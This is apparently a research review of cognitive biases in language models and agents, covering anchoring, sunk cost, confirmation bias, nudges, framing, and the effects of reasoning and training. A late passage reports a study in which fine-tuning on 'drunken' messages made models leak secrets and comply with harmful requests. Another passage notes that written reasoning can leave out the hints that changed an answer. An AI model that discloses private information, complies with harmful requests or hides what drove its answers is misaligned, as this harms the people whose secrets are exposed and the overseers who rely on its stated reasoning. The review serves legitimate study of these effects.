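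A bias towards "no" could itself have more than one cause. The model may be rejecting what the question proposes, favouring the word "no", or favouring whichever answer the prompt lists last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities with 1.35 million answers from ten frontier models to 20 dilemmas. He asked about each course of action in both directions ("approve" or "oppose") and listed "yes" first in some prompts and "no" first in others. His score compares how often a model endorses a course when that takes a "yes" with how often it does so when that takes a "no". A model that always said "no" would score −1, and a consistent one would score 0. Using both orders, the score splits into two parts:

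effect of the word = (score with "yes" first + score with "no" first) / 2

effect of position = (score with "yes" first − score with "no" first) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. The word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21, so the model's moral views had little effect on the score. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a score of 0.42. Other new models leaned towards the word "yes". The bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 therefore does not reliably predict how newer models behave, although all those tested were somewhat sensitive to the form of the question.

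Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models' moral views match people's do not hold up.

The problem also extends to questions with a correct answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on legal, medical and financial cases, using plain and negated questions such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Models with good average accuracy almost never got every version of a question right. Each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions, so this standard is very strict. A model that was right 95% of the time, with random errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. Negated questions can confuse people too, and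 a plain "no" in reply to one is often ambiguous.

Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, without "yes", "no" or labelled options, and used a second model to record each decision. Two different recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The decisions also correlated well (typically 0.87) with the answering models' ratings on graded scales. The answering models' judgments of the dilemmas were apparently fairly stable, but a single yes-or-no question could easily misrepresent them.

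## Anchoring, sunk cost and confirmation bias in agents

A yes-or-no question gives the model everything it needs in one prompt. An agent has to look for information, so what it sees or does first may affect where it looks next and when it stops. Psychologists have described three biases that could interfere with this search: anchoring, sunk cost and confirmation bias.

In Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment, people saw an arbitrary number, either 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) explains that people start from a value they already have and adjust it, which usually works well but also leads to predictable errors.

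Barry Staw's 1976 experiment tested a form of sunk cost bias that became known as "escalation of commitment". Participants divided research money between two company divisions, and were most likely to keep funding a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to people feeling accountable for their own choices. Later evidence is weaker. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists one mixed result and one failure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

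Confirmation bias also affects which evidence people look at. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and others, cited in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), found that people tend to choose information that agrees with what they already think.

### Anchors in questions and negotiations

Bose's model ignored an anchor when it knew the answer and repeated the anchor when it could not know. Repeating it may be sensible if the number looks like a clue. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) rules this out by telling the models that the number came from a roulette wheel. It tested six small, old models, including GPT-2. The models might have seen the original question about African countries in training, so the paper used it only as a check and took its main results from new questions, for example about French-speaking countries.

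Valencia-Clavijo calculated how likely each model was to give each answer from 0% to 100%, then used those probabilities to compute its average answer. Replacing a low anchor with one 55 points higher usually raised this average, though the size of the increase varied widely between models. People's answers shift in the same direction. But a model this simple may just be more likely to write a number close to one it has recently read, which would produce the same shift without any estimation.

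Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring in price negotiations. One copy of a model sold an item from an online listing and another copy bought it, each with its own target price. In one version, the researchers told the seller to open above its target. They scored the buyer as follows:

buyer's score = (limit − price paid) / (limit − buyer's target)

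The limit is 70% of the way from the buyer's target price to the seller's. A buyer who pays the target price scores 1, and one who pays more than the limit scores below 0. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530, so the limit was $2,244. Without the instruction, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled on $2,150, which gave the buyer a score of 0.13. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450, which gave the buyer a score of −0.29.

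The buyer's average score fell by between 0.37 and 0.63 in the four models tested, which means the price rose by about 26% to 44% of the gap between the two targets. Warning the buyer about the tactic recovered only part of the loss. The buyers also judged the outcome poorly. In 32 of the 50 negotiations between copies of GPT-4o that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening offer, although prices were higher.

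Research on people correctly predicted that a high opening offer would raise the final price, but the cause may not be anchoring. If two negotiators meet halfway, they will settle on a higher price when the seller starts higher, even if the buyer's idea of a fair price has not changed. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder throughout. Asking the buyer privately what the item was worth, before and after the opening offer, would show whether the offer had changed its judgement.

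### Standing by one's own choice

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of two divisions and, five years later, divided another $20 million between them. In a second version, a predecessor had made the first investment. When the division that received the first investment had done badly, o4-mini gave that division $4.65 million if the model had chosen it and $5.18 million if the predecessor had.

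This is the reverse of Staw's result, although the difference is small. The difference may not be due to responsibility, because the version in which the model made the first choice also included a warning that its job depended on sound judgement, which could have made it more careful. The scenario also stayed close to the original, even in its dates, so the model may have recognised a textbook mistake and avoided it. Bose likewise found no sunk-cost effect when the prompt made the better choice fairly obvious.

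The same model did favour a failing division in a more dramatic story, giving it 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The character it played had championed the division for two decades, owned stock options tied to it, and was worried about a divorce and a child's college fees. The study had no control version without these pressures. The stock options alone would give the character a selfish reason to favour the division, so o4-mini may have been playing the role well.

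Barkett and colleagues also report that two copies of the model deciding as equals kept funding the failing division in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one only advised the other. But the paper's numbers for this experiment are inconsistent. It gives the average share for one division as 0.992 and 0.462 in the two groups but 0.487 overall, which is impossible for groups of almost equal size.

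There is better evidence that models stand by their own answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick a city's latitude from two options. They then asked again, usually with advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Showing the answer made no difference when the researchers labelled it as another model's. Whether an answer is the model's own therefore seems to matter in at least some situations, although Gemma had invested nothing in its first answer.

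### Searching invented worlds

Xiao and Yu tested all three biases in agents that had to search for their answers. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 very short documents. A program invented the names and facts, so a model could not know the answers from its training. Each agent had a fixed number of actions. It could use each one to run a keyword search, which returned brief extracts from up to three documents, or to open one document in full.

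In each test, Xiao and Yu changed one starting condition and left the question and documents the same. The table shows the harm in percentage points compared with a matched control.

| Model | Misleading document first: more wrong answers | Record of failed work: fewer changes of strategy | Wrong hypothesis: fewer correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
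| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Not tested | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

Fable 5's results are incomplete because it often returned empty replies and its safety filter blocked the invented work histories. Among the other nine models, how strongly a model showed one bias poorly predicted how strongly it showed another. For example, MiniMax M2.5 was the most sensitive to document order, but a record of failed work had no effect on it. Testers therefore can't assume a model is generally prone to human biases or generally free of them.

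### The order of search results

In one question, Xiao and Yu asked the agent who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contained one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only which candidate's document came first. The agent had three actions, enough to search once and open two documents.

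Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. These figures depend partly on how often each model gave an answer. GLM-5 had the smallest rise, but it declined to choose in 89% of runs, compared with 3% for Opus 5.

In another version, the prompt contained all five relevant documents in full and the agent did not search. Their order then changed the rate of wrong answers by at most one point in nine models and by 7.5 points in Qwen3-Next. This suggests that order matters more when an agent has to search, but the question was also easier with all five documents, because the agent could count three for Ashdown and two for Morrow, while the first page of search results had one for each. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two versions are not equally difficult.

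This probably isn't anchoring in the human sense. Tversky and Kahneman's anchor was an arbitrary number that shifted an estimate, whereas the first search result is real evidence, and the agent only has to choose between two names.

The effect could instead come from limited search, where an agent reads the first result, finds an answer and stops. That explanation fits Opus 5. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs in which it opened a document supporting the right one, and in 43% of the other 142. The explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol or MiniMax, which still gave the wrong answer in 69% and 66% of the runs in which they had opened a correct document.

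An agent that has seen one document on each side needs a way to break the tie. Search engines usually put better results first, so preferring the first result may be a sensible habit outside the experiment. Telling agents that the results were in random order would show whether they preferred the first result for this reason.

### A record of failed work

Another question was which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials had founded. The answer was at the end of a chain of four documents. A separate chain began with the event's organising committee and led to the wrong organisation.

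Xiao and Yu gave one group of agents a history of ten searches along the dead end, as if the agents had already made them. A control group's history had ten searches of the same form and nearly the same length, but about unrelated people. A third group started with no history. Xiao and Yu then counted an agent as having changed strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain.

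The two comparisons separate the effect of a long history from the effect of failed work:

total drop = (no history − unrelated history) + (unrelated history − dead-end history)

Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the unrelated history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The length of the history therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the 76.5-point drop, and the failed work for the other 63.5. Length had no effect on the other eight models tested, but the failed work made seven of them change strategy less often, by 3.6 to 17.4 points.

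To test whether ownership mattered, Xiao and Yu summarised the dead-end searches in a note. They told some agents that they were continuing their own session and others that a previous assistant had done the work. If Staw's explanation applied, agents would have persisted more with their own work. No model showed a detectable difference. The largest gap, which could be chance, was in the opposite direction, with Qwen3-Next changing strategy 8 points less often when told the work was someone else's.

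Psychology thus correctly predicted that failed work would make agents persist, but probably for the wrong reason. A simpler explanation is that the dead-end history contains misleading names that seem relevant to the question, and the agent keeps searching for them, much as models in the Milgram-like experiment continued a record of button presses. Qwen3-Next's rate had already fallen sharply after two dead-end searches, which fits this explanation better than a reluctance that grows with the effort spent. Giving agents the same names in a short note, with no record of any work, would help distinguish the two explanations.

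The ownership test was also rather weak, because the agents only read a statement that the work was theirs. Kumaran and colleagues found an ownership effect when Gemma saw an answer it had actually given. In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu had agents do the failed work themselves by rigging the agents' first five searches to favour the dead end. Among the runs that went on to an ordinary search, 78% to 99% changed strategy in nine models and 49% did in Haiku 4.5. But many runs ended before that point, and Xiao and Yu didn't compare the results with runs where someone else had done the work, so this version doesn't settle whether ownership makes agents persist. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it first appears, because Staw's ownership effect has replicated poorly.

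### A wrong hypothesis

To test for confirmation bias, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, express some doubt about it and ask the agent to check it. The questions were about who wrote a fictional work. Three first-hand records from the time supported the right author, and three later records supported the wrong one.

The suggestion reduced accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six models but had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The six models went wrong at different stages:

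- GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Luna's searches turned up at least one document supporting the right author in 76% of runs without the suggestion and 20.5% with it.
- Qwen3-Next usually found such a document but often left it unopened. The share of runs in which it opened one fell from 58% to 25.5%.
- Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened one but often still answered wrongly. MiniMax gave the suggested answer in 45% of the runs in which it had read opposing evidence.

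The failures of Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next resemble people's preference for information that agrees with their views, but Luna may just have copied the user's words into its searches. It put the suggested name in 79% of its searches when the user suggested it, and in 14% otherwise. The search tool matches keywords, so searches with that name tend to return documents that mention it.

Human confirmation bias also usually concerns a person's own belief, whereas here the user supplied the hypothesis. When agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, their accuracy changed less, and the only clear change was an improvement in GLM-5. This comparison isn't exact, because an agent's own hypothesis could name a different person from the user's. A correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by up to 30.5 points. Trust in the user, or a tendency to agree with users, could therefore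 explain the harm at least as well as confirmation bias.

Telling the agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points, nearly undoing the harm. With the same instruction, MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, which suggests that a model can look at both sides and still weigh them badly. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more opposing evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read.

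### Defaults and suggestions

People can also influence an agent through the design of the page it uses. A nudge steers choices by changing how options appear, without removing any of them or changing what they cost. A pre-ticked box is a common example.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight older models a game that people had already played. Players choose between baskets containing hidden numbers of prizes, some worth more than others, and can spend points to reveal the numbers. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not marked as the default and 88% of the time when it was. When it was the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it essentially every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did.

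The default was the basket with the most prizes, so always taking it was a reasonable strategy. GPT-4o mini averaged almost 180 points with a default and 143 without one, which is fewer than a player choosing at random would earn. Suggestions did more harm. At the start of some rounds, the game recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number. People took this suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about as much as people did (171 points). With an early suggestion, it earned no more than 159, while people's earnings barely changed.

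Timing also mattered. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched to it 34% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% for o3-mini. Most of the other models still took late suggestions more often than people did. "Hypersensitive" therefore fairly describes the models' responses to early suggestions, but not every model's response to every nudge.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six of them buy groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the nudges would choose the promoted one half the time. With reasoning switched off, the agents chose it 92% of the time when the shop had preselected it and 96%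 when a label said it had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers write that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the original experiment, but they give no human percentages.

These choices are not clearly mistakes. The user asked only for the agent's preferred products, so the agent had no reason to reject a preselected one. Customer satisfaction is also useful information about a product, and an agent could use it without trying to follow the crowd.

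The usual explanation for why defaults influence people is that people prefer the status quo and want to avoid the effort of comparing alternatives. This explanation fits models less well because, as Halimeh and colleagues point out, models lack the limits on thinking that usually account for human biases. Agents may instead treat a default as a recommendation. If so, they should stop favouring a preselected product when the shop discloses on the page that it picked the product at random.

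## How training and longer reasoning change the biases

Psychologists often use dual-process theory to explain biases such as anchoring. According to the theory, people make some judgements quickly, by association, and others through slow, deliberate reasoning. It attributes biases to the quick judgements and holds that deliberate reasoning can override them. For example, suppose a sandwich and a drink cost $11 together, and the sandwich costs $10 more than the drink. Many people immediately think the drink costs $1. Anyone who checks will see that the sandwich would then cost $11 and the total would be $12, so the drink must cost 50 cents.

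Reasoning models write out steps that look a lot like deliberation. If these steps also work like deliberation, a model should become less biased as it writes more.

Earlier research had shown that biases differ between models. Kraishan recounts that, after Binz and Schulz's early tests of GPT-3, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. By contrast, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three other biases were mostly stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Both studies compared models with different training, so neither could show what happens when the same model reasons for longer.

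### Longer reasoning

In October 2026, Kraishan tested this with 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Five scenarios covered each of six biases, including loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen answered every scenario ten times with the biasing element and ten times without it. Kraishan repeated this with different limits on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the reasoning models could use before answering, for a total of 12,350 requests.

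Each score is the shift in the average answer as a share of the largest possible shift, with a positive sign for the human direction. If a high anchor raises the average from 4.0 to 5.6 on a scale with 11 options, where the largest possible shift is 10 points, the score is:

(5.6 − 4.0) / 10 = +0.16

A fall of the same size would score −0.16. To measure how easily the models were swayed in either direction, Kraishan ignored the sign and counted both as 0.16.

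On this measure, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. Reasoning models scored 0.03 higher on average than matched models that answered directly, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The test covered less reasoning than the token limits suggest. Kraishan recorded how many tokens the models used, and the averages were often only weakly related to the limit.

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
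|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude reasoned noticeably more from one limit to the next, and even its longest average was under 500 words. GPT-5.1 reasoned either briefly or not at all. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when told not to, so Kraishan had to compare them with related models that answer directly. The results are decent evidence that a few hundred extra words of reasoning don't help with questions like these, but they don't show what much longer reasoning would do.

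The direction of the effects varied between biases:

| Bias | Average score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |

All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans. The effects for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were in the opposite direction in all seven, but only the framing result was statistically significant.

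Loss aversion has the largest score but falls short of significance because its five scenarios gave very different results. Asking seven models the same question many times reveals little about how they would respond to a different one. With five scenarios per bias, a single unusual scenario can change the average a great deal.

The reversed framing score also depends on whether Kraishan applied the benchmark's signs correctly, which remains unclear. The finding about longer reasoning doesn't depend on this, because it doesn't use the sign. If the reversals are real, post-training may have pushed models past neutrality, as Kraishan suggests. On the loss-aversion questions, for instance, a model that cared only about average payoffs would appear to have the opposite of the human bias.

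Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

These results are at most weak evidence against dual-process theory as an account of people. The theory says that deliberation can correct a first impression, and people can also use deliberation to find reasons for that impression. The results are a bigger problem for the comparison between human deliberation and a model's written working. Kraishan cites research in which models' written reasoning left out hints that had changed their answers, so a model can produce pages of working without examining what biased it.

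### Reasoning models and gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, February 2026) seems to contradict Kraishan's study. Ge and colleagues had 20 models and 360 people in the United States choose between pairs of gambles. Six of the models were snapshots from partway through the training of the Olmo 3 models. The study compared the choices of both models and people with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

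The leading reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the agent's, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the highest average payoff. No leading model's choices closely matched people's. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were less human-like than the conversational ones.

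Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it. But their gain and loss versions describe different outcomes, unlike the two versions of the disease problem, which describe the same outcome. In one pair, the gain version offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain win of 3,500, and the loss version offers a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average in the gain version and −4,000 in the loss version.

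| Type of chooser | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average payoff | Gamble | Certain loss |
| Follows prospect theory | Certain win | Gamble |
| Always plays safe | Certain win | Certain loss |

Ge and colleagues count choices as consistent when they reverse between the two versions. Someone who follows prospect theory perfectly would therefore get the maximum score, and someone who always chooses the safe option would score zero. This could explain why people scored higher than the conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers. The reasoning models' close match with the payoff-maximising agent is better evidence that they lack the human pattern, because prospect theory predicts the opposite choices in this pair.

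The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. The reasoning models were less rational, though, when the prompt replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading ones then chose somewhat less like a payoff-maximising agent, and most of the smaller open ones much less so. Their rationality seems to depend partly on having numbers to calculate with.

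Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference between the two kinds of model. They base this on comparing open models that come in both versions. For example, the mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 7B chose much more like the payoff-maximising agent than the conversational version did. In Olmo 3, the difference was already visible after supervised tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The conversational Olmo began as a copy of the reasoning version from the end of that stage, so its later tuning apparently made it less rational. However, these comparisons use only three basic pairs of gambles, and the two versions of a model may differ in more than mathematical training.

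### How both results can be true

Training may change a bias even if extra reasoning when answering does not. A model that has learned to multiply each payoff by its probability and compare the results can do so in a few lines, so a longer answer adds nothing. A model that hasn't learned this may use the extra length to discuss other considerations.

Ge and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models choose more rationally, while asking for a mathematical one often undid part of the gain in conversational models. But the prompts did not fix whether the explanation came before or after the choice, so the models may sometimes have justified a choice they had already made.

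The difference between the tasks may matter just as much. A model can calculate the answer to a choice between two gambles, but there is no formula for what share of a budget a manager should spend on a campaign, or for how far to discount an irrelevant number. If so, reasoning would remove biases mainly where there is a procedure to follow. Kraishan points out that two reasoning models in Knipper and colleagues' study resisted framing better than other models but did no better on the other biases. Persuasion also still worked on the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested.

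Neither study can separate these explanations. Kraishan turned reasoning on and off in Claude and GPT-5.1 but did not test them on gambles like those Ge and colleagues used. Ge and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning within a model. Researchers could give the gambles to one model with reasoning on and off, and the management scenarios to the paired open models.

### Pretraining and post-training

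Mathematical training may remove a bias, but Itzhak and colleagues concluded in 2023 that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, can add one. One of their tests measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. When both chances are four times as high, many switch to the certain $3,000, even though the 80% chance of $4,000 has a higher average payoff of $3,200.

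The score is the rise in the share of answers choosing the $3,000 option when that option becomes certain, so a rise from 70% to 90% would score 0.20. GPT-3 scored 0.00, a later version trained to follow instructions scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Instruction tuning raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.03 to 0.29.

A score of zero doesn't necessarily indicate good judgement, though. In another test, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Mistral's base version scored 0.31 on the certainty effect once the prompt included a few unrelated examples of how to answer, about the same as the tuned version without them. Tuning may have taught Mistral to answer the question properly, which revealed a bias it already had. The other base models still showed little bias with such examples, so this can't explain every case.

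In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own usual data and on the other's. They repeated this three times with different random settings. They then scored every tuned model on 32 biases and checked whether scores were more similar between models with the same base or between models with the same tuning data.

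The base model mattered more than the tuning data. On a measure of how well the groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the groups based on base model were only loosely separated, so the base model is far from determining everything. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

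Exposure to human writing can't by itself explain why OLMo and T5 scored in opposite directions on the certainty effect, because both learned from large amounts of human text. With their usual tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 and T5 scored 0.17, and most of the versions with swapped data kept the direction of their base model. The two models also differ in architecture, which may contribute to the difference in scores.

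Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in a chatbot but not in its base model, which seems to point to post-training rather than pretraining as the source. Itzhak and colleagues would say that pretraining can leave a hidden tendency that tuning then brings out. That fits the Mistral result, but a tendency that doesn't show in a base model's answers is hard to distinguish from no tendency. The swap by Itzhak and colleagues also left out training on human feedback and in mathematical reasoning, which could change biases more than ordinary instruction tuning does.

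### Biases and a model's internal numbers

Researchers can also look for the source of a bias in a model's internal numbers. Walsh and Barkett (2026) tried this with the realization effect in *Representation Without Control*. People tend to take more risk while a loss exists only on paper, as when a share they still hold has fallen, and less once they have settled the loss.

Walsh and Barkett first gave 25 models stories about various gains and losses and asked how much they would bet after each. The models bet more after larger settled losses, while people bet less.

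The researchers then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal numbers between prompts about open outcomes and prompts about settled ones, using 756 pairs. This difference correctly identified the prompt about a settled outcome in 91% of a further set of pairs. But adding the difference to the model's internal numbers while it was answering didn't reliably change its bets. The median change was zero, and the average bet rose slightly whether the researchers pushed the model towards "settled" or "open".

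A model can therefore represent a distinction that matters in a theory of human psychology without using it to make the choice the theory explains. But Gemma's internal numbers showed only whether an outcome was open or settled, which is a fact about the story, not a bias. The models hadn't shown the human effect, so they may have had no such bias to control. Walsh and Barkett also altered only one layer of one model, so a different intervention might have worked.

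Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a similar method in *CogBias*. They altered the internal numbers of two much larger models, from the Llama and Qwen families, and reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. They chose which numbers to alter by comparing prompts that recommended a mental shortcut with prompts that warned against it, so the change may have acted like a general warning to be careful, without affecting whatever normally causes each bias. In Qwen, the change for judgement biases also lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points. Written warnings greatly reduced the models' preference for whichever option came first, but made judgement biases such as anchoring worse.

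### Training on drunken text

Drunk people are more likely to reveal secrets, and Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) tested whether the same is true of models trained on drunken writing. In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, they tuned several older models on more than 57,000 online messages that resembled texts people send while drunk. The tuned models were more likely to reveal private information and comply with harmful requests. The original GPT-4 rated passing on a secret as acceptable in 6% of the test stories, compared with 75% after tuning (Markovic, 2026, *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets*).

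Human behaviour correctly suggested the direction of this effect, but the mechanism must be different, because alcohol impairs a person's brain and the model only learned from text. The effect may also have little to do with drunkenness, because almost any extra tuning might have weakened the model's safeguards somewhat. Earlier studies found that even tuning on harmless data can do this.

To check whether tuning alone or bad spelling explained the result, Shetty and colleagues tuned models on ordinary conversations with added typing errors. The effect was much smaller, so neither can explain most of the result. Removing hostile messages from the drunken text didn't weaken the effect.

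These checks don't settle whether other kinds of text would have the same effect. The result would fit Marks and colleagues' theory that a model learns from training examples what sort of character to play, as does the earlier finding about insecure code. The models may have learned to imitate people who are careless about rules and other people's privacy. If so, messages from sober but indiscreet people should have a similar effect, but Shetty and colleagues did not tune a model on such messages.

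## Failures with no close human counterpart

Each test so far started from a human failure, so it could find only failures that people share. For *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked instead for questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. The exam has 544 prompts, 316 of them with images. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs, some of them steaming, and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

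*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of four prompts. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in all. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

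Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers all have to be right. If a model answered 97% of prompts correctly and its mistakes fell at random, the share of families it passed would be:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The top five did much better than 61%, so their mistakes must cluster on certain questions. These mistakes look more like weaknesses in particular skills than like the lapses of a distracted person, which could happen on any question.

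Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Since 58% of the prompts have images, mistakes were at least nearly twice as common on image prompts as on text prompts. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

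### How Google chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to judge that the question was simple, that a person could answer it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had answered every original question correctly.

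These rules make the exam good at finding failures but useless for estimating how common they are. It also can't show that models' mistakes are generally unlike people's, because its makers left out questions that people often get wrong.

The requirement that some model fail is looser than it sounds. Suppose all five models would answer a question correctly 95% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts is still:

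1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Almost two-thirds of such questions would therefore qualify. Some probably got into the exam through a chance mistake, which may help explain why the newest models get nearly all of them right.

The raters also did worse than the word "easy" suggests. They averaged 90.8% on one attempt at the original questions, while the best models scored 96% to 98% on the whole set. If the raters' mistakes were random, they would pass only about 21% of families. The true figure would be higher because people's mistakes cluster too, but the models' 85.8% is not evidence that people are more consistent.

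*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives better evidence of a difference in vision. It tested six leading models in July on 85 visual questions, such as counting the separate regions or tangled loops in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. That is a tiny sample, but each person scored at least 94%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the 85-point gap between their average and the best model's score.

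Consistency doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by the AI company Elorian, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer to several questions on all three attempts. For example, they replied that a library shelf had no room for two more books, although the picture showed gaps. Elorian picked these cases to make its point, so they don't show how often models agree on a mistake.

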